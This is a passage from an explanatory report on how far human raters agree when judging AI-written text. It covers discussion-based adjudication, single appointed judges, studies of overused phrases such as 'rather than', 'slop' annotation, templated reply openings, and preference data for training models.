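| Every member, compared with none, blamed contradictory evidence in the text | 0.23 |
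| Every member, compared with none, blamed a vague definition | 0.23 |
| Members wrote equal amounts, compared with one writing almost nothing | 0.23 |
| Two against one, compared with one against one | 0.51 |

Discussion therefore seems least likely to settle differences of taste. But workers gave their reasons for disagreeing after the discussion, and some may have blamed taste because they had failed to agree. Once the model included these reasons, there was no clear difference between the two tasks. The reason for a dispute may matter more than whether the task as a whole is subjective.

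When two raters disagree about whether "templated" covers a stock apology, a better definition could settle many disputes at once. If both recognise the template but only one dislikes it, more discussion may end the argument without changing either one's opinion.

Discussion made the workers more accurate at the task with the written definition. The researchers had correct answers for 25 of its sentences and compared the accuracy of four sets of labels: the workers' first labels, labels after a second look, labels after a second look with other people's votes visible, and labels after discussion. Only discussion clearly improved accuracy, so the benefit apparently came from exchanging arguments. However, the researchers left out answers of "irresolvable". This would raise the accuracy score if workers chose that option mainly when they would have been wrong. The study didn't test whether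 discussion improved judgments of sarcasm.

### When one person prevails

A confident rater may get her way without having the better argument. In Schaekermann and colleagues' study, groups were more likely to agree when one member did most of the writing. On sentences with known answers, these groups were also more likely to agree on the right answer, perhaps because the dominant writer was often the one who had spotted the decisive detail. This is somewhat reassuring about factual disputes, but it wouldn't help the company decide whether a stock apology is off-putting.

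Schaekermann and colleagues also looked at whether groups followed the initial majority. Groups that began split two against one settled on the majority's answer about half the time. They conclude that their design discourages groupthink, but the other half includes groups that never agreed, so the result doesn't show that groups often adopted the minority's answer. The workers also had a financial reason to agree, because they were offered an extra 50 cents if the whole group voted for the correct answer.

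Teachers who score essays have used discussion to settle disagreements for years. *Co-equal Participation and Accuracy Perceptions in Communal Writing Assessment* (Lindhardsen, 2020) describes a 2005 study by Johnson, Penny and others that compared discussed scores with the average of two independent scores, using an expert panel's scores as the standard. For overall quality, style, sentence formation and conventions, both methods came about equally close to the panel. Discussion came slightly closer for content and organisation, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. A company that only wants accurate scores could therefore average two independent ones instead of having raters discuss them.

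The same study checked whether one rater dominated the discussions by comparing each discussed score with the two raters' original scores. The discussed scores matched one rater's originals more often than the other's, though again the difference wasn't statistically significant. When one rater prevailed, the discussed scores still correlated at 0.86 with the experts' scores.

Lindhardsen studied 20 experienced raters of a Danish school-leaving exam in English. They scored essays alone and then met in pairs to agree on final scores. Some raters talked more than their partners, but both partners seemed to take a full part, and the raters believed their final scores were as accurate as possible. That belief isn't evidence of accuracy, because two people who have just persuaded each other will usually feel they got it right.

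Supporters of discussion also value it for reasons other than accuracy. They argue that a rater who has to defend a score will notice when her own reaction is eccentric, and that her partner can challenge it. The explanations might also be more useful to the company than the labels, because a developer can learn what to fix from a comment like "The second step repeats the first", but not from a flag that something is wrong.

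Ahmadi used discussion to train raters. Five doctoral students in English teaching scored 15 recordings of English learners, discussed other recordings over three sessions, and then scored the original 15 again. They discussed every score, even when they agreed, and found that they had sometimes given the same score for different reasons. A meeting about only the disputed replies would not reveal such differences. The students became more consistent and felt more confident, but there was no comparison group, and scoring the same recordings twice may have helped.

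### Keeping the first answers

Two raters may agree on every item after a discussion, but this doesn't show how often they would agree when working alone. In the example of 100 replies, the two employees start with a kappa of 0.23. If they talk through all 14 disputes and record only their agreed judgments, kappa rises to 1. They might still disagree just as often on the next 100 replies. The company can find out whether the discussion gave them a common standard by having them judge new replies separately.

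Lu and colleagues kept both raters' original answers and used them to calculate agreement. The raters agreed on whether an individual reply was acceptable 88% of the time (kappa 0.73), but chose exactly the same set of acceptable replies in only 62% of situations. If the researchers had published only agreed labels, readers would have seen one failure rate, probably between 5% and 11.5%, and would not have known that the raters had disagreed.

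The situations came in pairs, with a preference meant to apply in only one of each pair. In 16 of the 200 pairs, both raters thought it applied in the other one instead. All 16 were among the 107 pairs that the researchers had revised before the check, and the raters confirmed the original labels on all 93 unrevised pairs. This suggests that the revisions had reversed the meaning of some situations. The pattern would have been much harder to find if the researchers had overwritten the original labels with the raters' answers. They recommend reviewing such cases instead of automatically changing the labels.

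The company can do the same at almost no cost. For each reply, it should save both first judgments, the final label, the rule that produced that label and the name of anyone who broke a tie. It can then recalculate the fault rate under a different rule.

### The case for one appointed judge

Another option is to put one person in charge from the start. Hamel Husain's *How many people should annotate my LLM outputs?* (2025) recommends that most small and medium-sized companies appoint one expert as a "benevolent dictator" on quality, such as a psychologist for a mental-health chatbot or a customer service director for automated support. This person can take advice but makes the final decision. Husain argues that this prevents conflicting labels and stops teams from getting stuck in arguments. He accepts that large organisations, or those that work across different cultures, may need several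 raters and should then measure their agreement.

Letting one employee settle disagreements is good advice for many product decisions. A company needs its emails to sound consistent, and a compromise between two editors may please neither. If the employee decides that no reply should open with an apology, developers have a clear rule. They don't need a survey to establish it, because the company gave her the authority to make it.

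But appointing one judge only keeps disagreement out of the data. Her colleagues may still disagree with her, and her standards can drift. Husain also suggests that a team that needs five experts to judge one interaction may have made its product too broad. That may be true of some products, but experts disagree about narrow subjects too, as they did about the legal research reports.

An appointed judge can also set a standard for other people to apply. *In Search of Ambiguity* (Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease, 2021) proposes a procedure in which online workers first look for examples that the instructions don't clearly cover. The person who commissioned the work then labels some of them to clarify the task before the main labelling begins. If a colleague at the company asked whether an invitation to write again counts as templated, the employee could answer once, in writing, so that nobody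 has to guess.

The company can then test whether other people can apply her standard. She writes a page of instructions with examples, and two colleagues use it to label 50 new replies on their own. About half should be replies she considers templated, so that nobody can score well by passing everything. If her colleagues match her on 46 of the 50, they can apply her standard. If they match her on only 30, she probably hasn't put much of it into words.

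Even 46 out of 50 wouldn't show that anyone else cares about the standard, because people can follow a rule they consider pointless. To find out whether customers share her view, the company would have to show them pairs of replies, one templated and one not, and ask which they prefer, without giving them her instructions. If they chose the templated reply half the time, she could still ban templates as house style, but the company couldn't claim that customers prefer replies without them.

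## Whether templated text is judged worse: one rater against several

The company's argument about stock apologies closely resembles a complaint that reviewers have begun to make about the phrase "rather than" in research writing. Zamaraeva and colleagues found that its use in papers on language technology rose from 0.13 times per 1,000 words in 2019 to 0.99 in 2026. Papers they had recent OpenAI models write used it even more often. Zamaraeva and colleagues then asked raters A and B from the kappa example whether the phrase annoyed them.

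### A thousand uses of one phrase

The researchers drew 248 uses from 2019 papers, 652 from a broad sample of 2026 papers, and 100 from the 22 papers from 2026 that each used the phrase at least 35 times. A and B saw the uses one at a time in random order, each with the sentences before and after it but without the paper's title or year. Their instructions were to mark a use as annoying if it annoyed them for any reason.

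| Source | Uses | Annoyed A | Annoyed B | Annoyed either | Annoyed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 papers | 248 | 1.6% | 0% | 1.7% | 0% |
| 2026 papers | 652 | 11.5% | 8.3% | 17.9% | 2.0% |
| 2026 papers with the most uses | 100 | 12% | 12% | 18% | 6% |

Either rater alone would have reached the same conclusion about the two years, but they would have given an editor very different lists of sentences to fix. In the broad 2026 sample, 116 uses annoyed at least one rater and only 13 annoyed both. That overlap is small, though larger than the overlap of about 6 expected if each rater had picked uses at random at their own rate (75 × 54 / 652).

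The share of uses counted as annoying in 2026 is 2% if both raters have to object and 18% if one objection is enough. The contrast with 2019 holds under both rules, though it is less certain when both raters have to object. If the 13 uses that both raters flagged had been distributed at random among the 900 uses in the 2019 and broad 2026 samples, the chance of all 13 being from 2026 would be about 1.5%.

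Momentary slips don't explain why the raters flagged different uses. Each rater saw 80 uses a second time without knowing it. Rater A gave the same label to 61 of them (76%) and rater B to 67 (84%). Only seven of A's 19 changes involved "annoying" (three to it and four away from it), and only two of B's 13 did (both to it).

The raters labelled the uses in two batches on different days. B became stricter, flagging 5.6% of the 2026 uses in the first batch and 10.0% in the second. A's rate for 2026 stayed the same, but all four of A's flags on 2019 uses came in the second batch. These changes can't account for the difference between the years, because each batch mixed the two years and both raters flagged far more 2026 uses than 2019 uses in each batch.

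### How they could agree on the year but not the sentence

A and B seem to dislike similar things but notice them in different places. Zamaraeva and colleagues had a language model rate, from −2 to +2, how favourably each sentence presented the two things it contrasted. In "meaningful signals rather than artifacts", for example, the writer praises signals and belittles artifacts. In the uses that annoyed A, the preferred option scored 2.2 points above the rejected one on average, compared with 0.9 points in the uses A accepted. For B, the gaps were 1.6 and 0.9.

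Loaded contrasts like these became more common, but not by enough to explain the result. Writers presented the rejected option negatively in 42% of uses in 2019 and 55% in 2026, while annoyance rose much more.

Some writers use the phrase to disown a stronger claim, as in "a hypothesis rather than a tested mechanism", and this second feature fits better. In a later set of 400 uses, none of the 40 from 2019 papers were disavowals, compared with 19 of the 179 readable ones from 2026 papers. Across the whole set, A flagged 52% of disavowals and 9% of other uses, and B flagged 21% and 5%. If a new habit annoys two readers some of the time, both will flag more text from the year it appeared, even if they seldom flag the same sentence.

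### Reasons for caution

Both raters co-wrote the study and expected the 2026 uses to annoy them more. Hiding the year stopped them from deliberately applying that expectation, but a rater can still infer the year from some sentences, such as one that mentions a recent model. When A and B later read short passages from the same papers, A thought 47% of the 2026 passages and 7% of the 2019 ones were probably machine-written. B's figures were 27% and 0%.

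Still, suspicion doesn't seem to have driven A's labels, since A was no more likely to be annoyed by uses from papers whose passages seemed machine-written. B was somewhat more likely to be, so suspicion may have influenced B's labels more.

The instructions may also have led the raters to look for one kind of fault. Their example of "annoying" was an invented sentence that rejected "inaccurate, unreliable" results, which nobody would choose.

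Another author labelled 51 of the uses and reacted quite differently. This rater found 12 of 16 uses from 2019 annoying (75%) and 17 of 26 from the broad 2026 sample (65%). The researchers didn't use these labels in their results. With so few uses, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 28 points either way, so the labels don't contradict the ten-point rise that A found. But anyone relying on this rater alone would have concluded that the phrase was equally annoying in both years.

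"Annoying" also isn't the same as "worse". A reviewer can find a phrase tiresome and still think the paper is clear and correct.

### A comparison that depends on the rater

The contrast between 2019 and 2026 was large enough to survive the differences between A and B. A smaller contrast was not. Zamaraeva and colleagues had GPT-6-sol, an OpenAI model, write whole papers from the titles and abstracts of real ones. A and B then judged uses from these papers, mixed with new uses from real 2026 papers:

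| | Real 2026 papers (180 uses) | GPT-6-sol's papers (67 uses) |
|---|---|---|
| Annoyed A | 17.9% | 11.9% |
| Annoyed B | 5.0% | 14.9% |
| Annoyed either | 19.6% | 23.9% |
| Annoyed both | 2.8% | 3.0% |

Going by rater B's labels alone, GPT-6-sol's uses were three times as likely to annoy, a statistically significant difference. Rater A's labels alone show no clear difference, with a slight lean in the model's favour. When the two raters' labels are combined, the difference nearly disappears under either combining rule.

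This looks like a rater-by-system interaction. B's gap between the two sources is about 16 points higher than A's, and by a rough calculation, chance would produce a mismatch this large only about one time in fifty. But the sample is small and several uses came from the same papers, so the real uncertainty is greater. Many of the real 2026 papers were probably also written with help from a language model, which makes any difference harder to find.

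The raters did agree about another model, GPT-5.6-sol, which wrote a paper and then revised it in response to a critical review. Both flagged a larger share of the uses from its revisions than from its first drafts. A flagged none of the 31 uses from the first drafts and 12 of the 36 from the revisions (33%). B flagged one from the first drafts (3%) and seven from the revisions (19%).

The study also includes uses from papers by two of Anthropic's Claude models, which only A has labelled so far. A flagged 10% of the uses in Claude's first drafts and 24% of those in GPT-6-sol's first drafts. A labelled all ten hidden repeats in this set the same way both times. But A and B have already disagreed about GPT-6-sol, so B could easily see a smaller gap between Claude and GPT-6-sol, or none at all. A also flagged 20% of all GPT-6-sol uses in this set, compared with 12% in the earlier one, so the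 figures from the two sessions shouldn't be combined.

### Professional editors and "slop"

People often call generic, low-quality AI text "slop". In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked 19 people in fields such as writing, linguistics and language technology what they meant by the term. Seven mentioned repetition and two mentioned templates. The researchers grouped both faults under "structure", one of seven categories. The other categories covered problems such as padding, irrelevance and factual errors.

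Three professional copy-editors, each with 15 to 30 years of experience, then read the same 45 news articles and ten short answers to search queries. For each text, they first said whether it was slop. They then highlighted the faulty passages and gave each one a category. The table calls the editors X, Y and Z:

| Editors | "Is this slop?" (kappa) | "Is this slop?" (AC1) | Overlap of highlighted passages | Structure (kappa) |
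|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | −0.12 | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.14 |
| X and Z | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| Y and Z | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.67 | 0.23 |

On the overall question, the editors agreed about as often as chance would predict. Shaib and colleagues warn that kappa looks poor here because slop was uncommon. Its rarity can explain only a little of the low kappa, since the editors called about 36% of the texts slop, whereas A and B flagged under 10% of uses. AC1 is also low. With only 55 texts, each kappa has a margin of error of about 0.25 either way, so modest agreement is possible but strong agreement is not.

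The overlap figures look much better, and the researchers take them to show moderate to high agreement about which passages are at fault. The figures measure how much of one editor's highlighting another editor also highlighted. But the published procedure counts two editors as overlapping completely when neither highlights anything, and the researchers applied it paragraph by paragraph, so every paragraph that both editors left unmarked raises the score. This may be why X and Y, who highlighted the least, have the highest overlap and also the lowest kappa on the overall question. The editors may well agree more about passages than about whole texts, but the overlap figures of 0.64 to 0.80 probably overstate their agreement about passages.

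The three editors agreed only weakly about structure, the category closest to the complaint about templates, even after three rounds of guided discussion (kappa 0.13, AC1 0.15). For news alone, the reported AC1 was higher, at 0.51, with a kappa of 0.11. However, the published figures for how often the category appeared are inconsistent. It appeared in about 41 of all 55 texts (74.5%) but only about 23 of the news articles (52.3%), so the other 18 would have to come from just ten short answers. Until this is resolved, the 0.51 is weak evidence that editors can agree about structure in news.

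Whether structural faults predicted the "slop" label depended on the kind of text. In the short answers, structure and factual errors were the strongest predictors. In the news articles, structure wasn't a significant predictor, but padding, irrelevance, incoherence, bias and tone were. The editors also seemed to weigh faults differently. On news, X's verdicts were associated with several kinds of fault, Y's were clearly associated only with padding, and Z's weren't clearly associated with any. A company that hired one of them to label its text would get labels based on that editor's own definition of slop.

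These figures measure agreement on individual texts. A and B also had low agreement on individual texts, yet they agreed about 2019 and 2026. The editors might likewise agree about which of two models produces more slop, but their kappas don't measure that.

### Templates are invisible in a single text

The low agreement on structure contrasts with the study by Qiu and colleagues, in which raters compared pairs of chatbot answers and agreed fairly well on how similar the answers were in form (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61). The tasks and measures differ, so the results aren't directly comparable. But those raters could look for patterns shared by two answers, whereas an editor with one article has to judge how much repetition within it is too much, and can't see whether the same model opens every article the same way.

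For Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh (2026), in *SlopBench*, this was a reason to collect many outputs for the same request. They gave 18 models 112 everyday writing tasks, such as reporting a delay or declining a discount, and ran each task up to ten times per model. One of their measures counts how often a model begins its replies to one task with the same five words. If $p$ is the share of the $N$ replies that have the most common opening, the score is

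$$100 \times \frac{p - 1/N}{1 - 1/N}$$

Subtracting $1/N$ means that a model that never repeats itself scores zero. If seven of ten replies share an opening, the score is 67. The measure is undefined for a single reply, because $p$ is always 1 and the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

The scores ranged from 25 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, where about three in ten replies shared an opening, to 91 for Mistral Large, where about nine in ten did. Many of the repeated openings in emails were greetings to the person named in the task, which is good practice. Removing greetings and headings lowered the scores by one to nine points, but Mistral Large still scored 90.

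A count like this can show repetition without any rater, but it can't show that readers mind. Roongta and colleagues tried to check that by having visitors to a website compare two models' replies to the same task and pick the sloppier one. The votes had almost no correlation with the overall slop score, which combines repeated openings with excess length, uniform paragraphs and stock expressions (−0.07, 95% interval −0.52 to 0.41). But the votes were too noisy to settle the question, since the ratings for 15 of the 18 models fell within the range the researchers would expect if all the models were equally sloppy.

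More votes alone wouldn't reduce the noise, because the website's rating method lets each new vote shift a model's rating as much as earlier votes did. Even with a better method, voters would still see only one reply from each model at a time, so someone who reads a single reply from Mistral Large can't tell that most of the other nine begin with the same words.

The voters may also have wanted different things. Roongta and colleagues cite a study of 115 voters on a similar site. The average correlation between one voter's ranking of the models and the overall ranking was 0.04, but a different method of calculating the rankings gave 0.43. Some of the mismatch therefore seems to come from the method, and some may come from how few votes each person casts.

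### How small annoyances add up

Even when raters judge one use at a time, their answers can be used to estimate what happens over a longer text. If each use annoys a reader with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $k$ uses does so is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

For A, $p$ was 11.5% in 2026 papers, and half of those papers used "rather than" six times or more. Six uses give $1 - 0.885^6$, or 52%:

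| Uses in the paper | Chance that at least one annoys A | Chance that at least one annoys B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 8% |
| 6 | 52% | 41% |
| 20 | 91% | 82% |

Zamaraeva and colleagues applied the formula to the actual number of uses in each paper. They estimate that 51% of 2026 papers contain a use that would annoy A and 42% contain one that would annoy B. For 2019 papers, the estimates are about 1% for A and at most 1% for B.

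The difference between years is much larger per paper than per use. Rater A flagged uses from 2026 about seven times as often as uses from 2019, and the average 2026 paper also contains eight uses, compared with 0.65 in 2019. Together, these give nearly ninety times as many annoying uses per paper, although this estimate rests on only four flags from 2019.

The independence assumption probably makes the estimate for B too high, because B's flags tended to fall in the same papers. Suppose that B found none of the uses annoying in half of the papers and 16.6% of them annoying in the other half. The overall rate would still be 8.3%, but the chance that a paper with six uses contained an annoying one would be 33% instead of 41%.

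The formula also leaves out annoyance at the repetition itself. A reader might accept each of six uses separately and still be irritated by the sixth. The labels show no such effect over short distances. When the three sentences on the screen contained a second "rather than", A flagged 9% of uses, compared with 12% otherwise, and B flagged 7%, compared with 9%. A felt they were growing more irritated as the work went on, but flagged uses at about the same rate throughout. Neither rater judged a whole paper, so it is still unknown how repetition affects someone who reads one from start to finish.

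The company's customers differ from its employee in the same way that a reader of one sentence differs from a reader of the whole paper. Suppose the old model opens 10% of its replies with the stock apology and the new one opens 70% with it. A customer can notice the repetition only after seeing the apology at least twice:

| Replies the customer has read | Old model: has seen it at least twice | New model: has seen it at least twice |
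|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 1% | 49% |
| 4 | 5% | 92% |
| 10 | 26% | Almost 100% |

A customer who has written to a company four times will easily notice that its replies follow a template, but a customer who writes once has no other replies to compare. If the company shows people one old reply and one new reply, it learns only how they look to a customer who writes once.

### Raters who prefer the stock phrase

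When people judge single responses, they may even favour the habit that annoyed A and B. Zamaraeva and colleagues looked at four public collections of pairwise preferences that developers use to train language models. People had made the choices in two of them, and language models in the others. The researchers estimated how the presence of "rather than" changed the odds that a rater would choose a response, after allowing for length:

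| Collection | Who chose | Odds multiplied by | Share choosing the response with the phrase, if only one has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | People | 1.37 | 58% |
| HelpSteer3 | People | 1.24 | 55% |
| Tülu 3 | GPT-4o | 1.09 | 52% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 0.99 | 50% |

The last column converts the odds into a share for two responses that are otherwise evenly matched. The preference is modest, and the phrase may not have caused it, because the researchers controlled only for length. A response that contrasts two options may also be more precise or better argued.

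They therefore ran a closer test on 424 sentences from research papers. Four reward models, which are programs trained on preferences to predict how much a rater would like a text, scored each original sentence and a version that replaced the "rather than" clause with one of the same length that drew no contrast. All four scored the original higher on average, and in 67% to 71% of individual cases. For three of them, the original's advantage was larger in the uses that had annoyed A than in those A had accepted, but there was no such pattern for B. The four models belong to one family, and a single replacement can't separate the effect of the contrast from the effect of the clause's content.

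Typicality bias, a liking for familiar wording, could contribute to such preferences. The data don't test this directly, because a "rather than" clause does more than sound familiar. But Zamaraeva and colleagues cite psychological research in which people often liked things more after seeing them repeatedly, though this effect weakened and then reversed after many exposures. A reader might therefore like a stock phrase at first but find it irritating after seeing it many times.

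They suggest that training on such preferences spreads the habit, because a rater who sees one response can reward the phrase but can't object to its repetition across a text. One test did not support this. They compared versions of Tülu 3 8B, an open model, from before and after preference training, and the later versions used the phrase no more often.

The preference data and the verdicts of A and B differ in more than the amount of text. The people who compared responses were choosing answers to general requests, while A and B were experienced reviewers reading research papers. Trained readers can disagree with general readers even about the same excerpts, as the fiction studies found. To isolate the effect of repetition, the company would have to ask the same people to compare the two models on single replies and on sets of ten. If they liked both models equally on single replies but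 disliked the templated one on sets, repetition would be the likely reason. Comparing sets would take far more reading, since 100 comparisons would involve 2,000 texts instead of 200.

### Sixty pairs out of a hundred

Suppose the company fine-tunes another version of its model to avoid the template. The employee compares 100 pairs of replies, one from each version, and prefers the untemplated model's reply in 60. How strong this evidence is depends on whose preference the company wants to know:

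| Whose preference | Assumed spread between raters | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The employee's own | Not needed | 50–69% |
| Raters in general | 8 points | 42–78% |
| Raters in general | 15 points | 29–91% |

The first interval estimates how she might split her choices over a very long run of similar pairs. It only just excludes an even split, and an exact test gives a p-value of 0.057, so even her own preference is somewhat uncertain.

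The second interval includes the 8-point spread between raters assumed earlier, which raises the standard error to 9.4 points and the margin to about 18. The third uses a spread of 15 points, about what the short-story study found among its seven students, and is so wide that we can infer almost nothing about other people from her 60 choices.

With a spread of 8 points, and no other evidence about what people prefer, there is roughly a one-in-five chance that the next rater would lean towards the templated model. Adding raters would narrow the interval for raters in general far more than adding pairs. If the first rater preferred the untemplated model in 600 of 1,000 pairs, that interval would still be 44–76%. If twenty people had judged five pairs each and chosen that model 60 times in total, the interval would be about 50–70%.

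The company should also check whether her preference changed as she rated more pairs. If she preferred the untemplated model in 25 of the first 50 pairs and 35 of the last 50, the rise of 20 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 19, so it would probably be more than chance. She could have been tired. But if she needed fifty pairs to notice the template, her early choices better reflect how a customer who writes once would react, and her later choices better reflect how support staff who read these replies all day would react.
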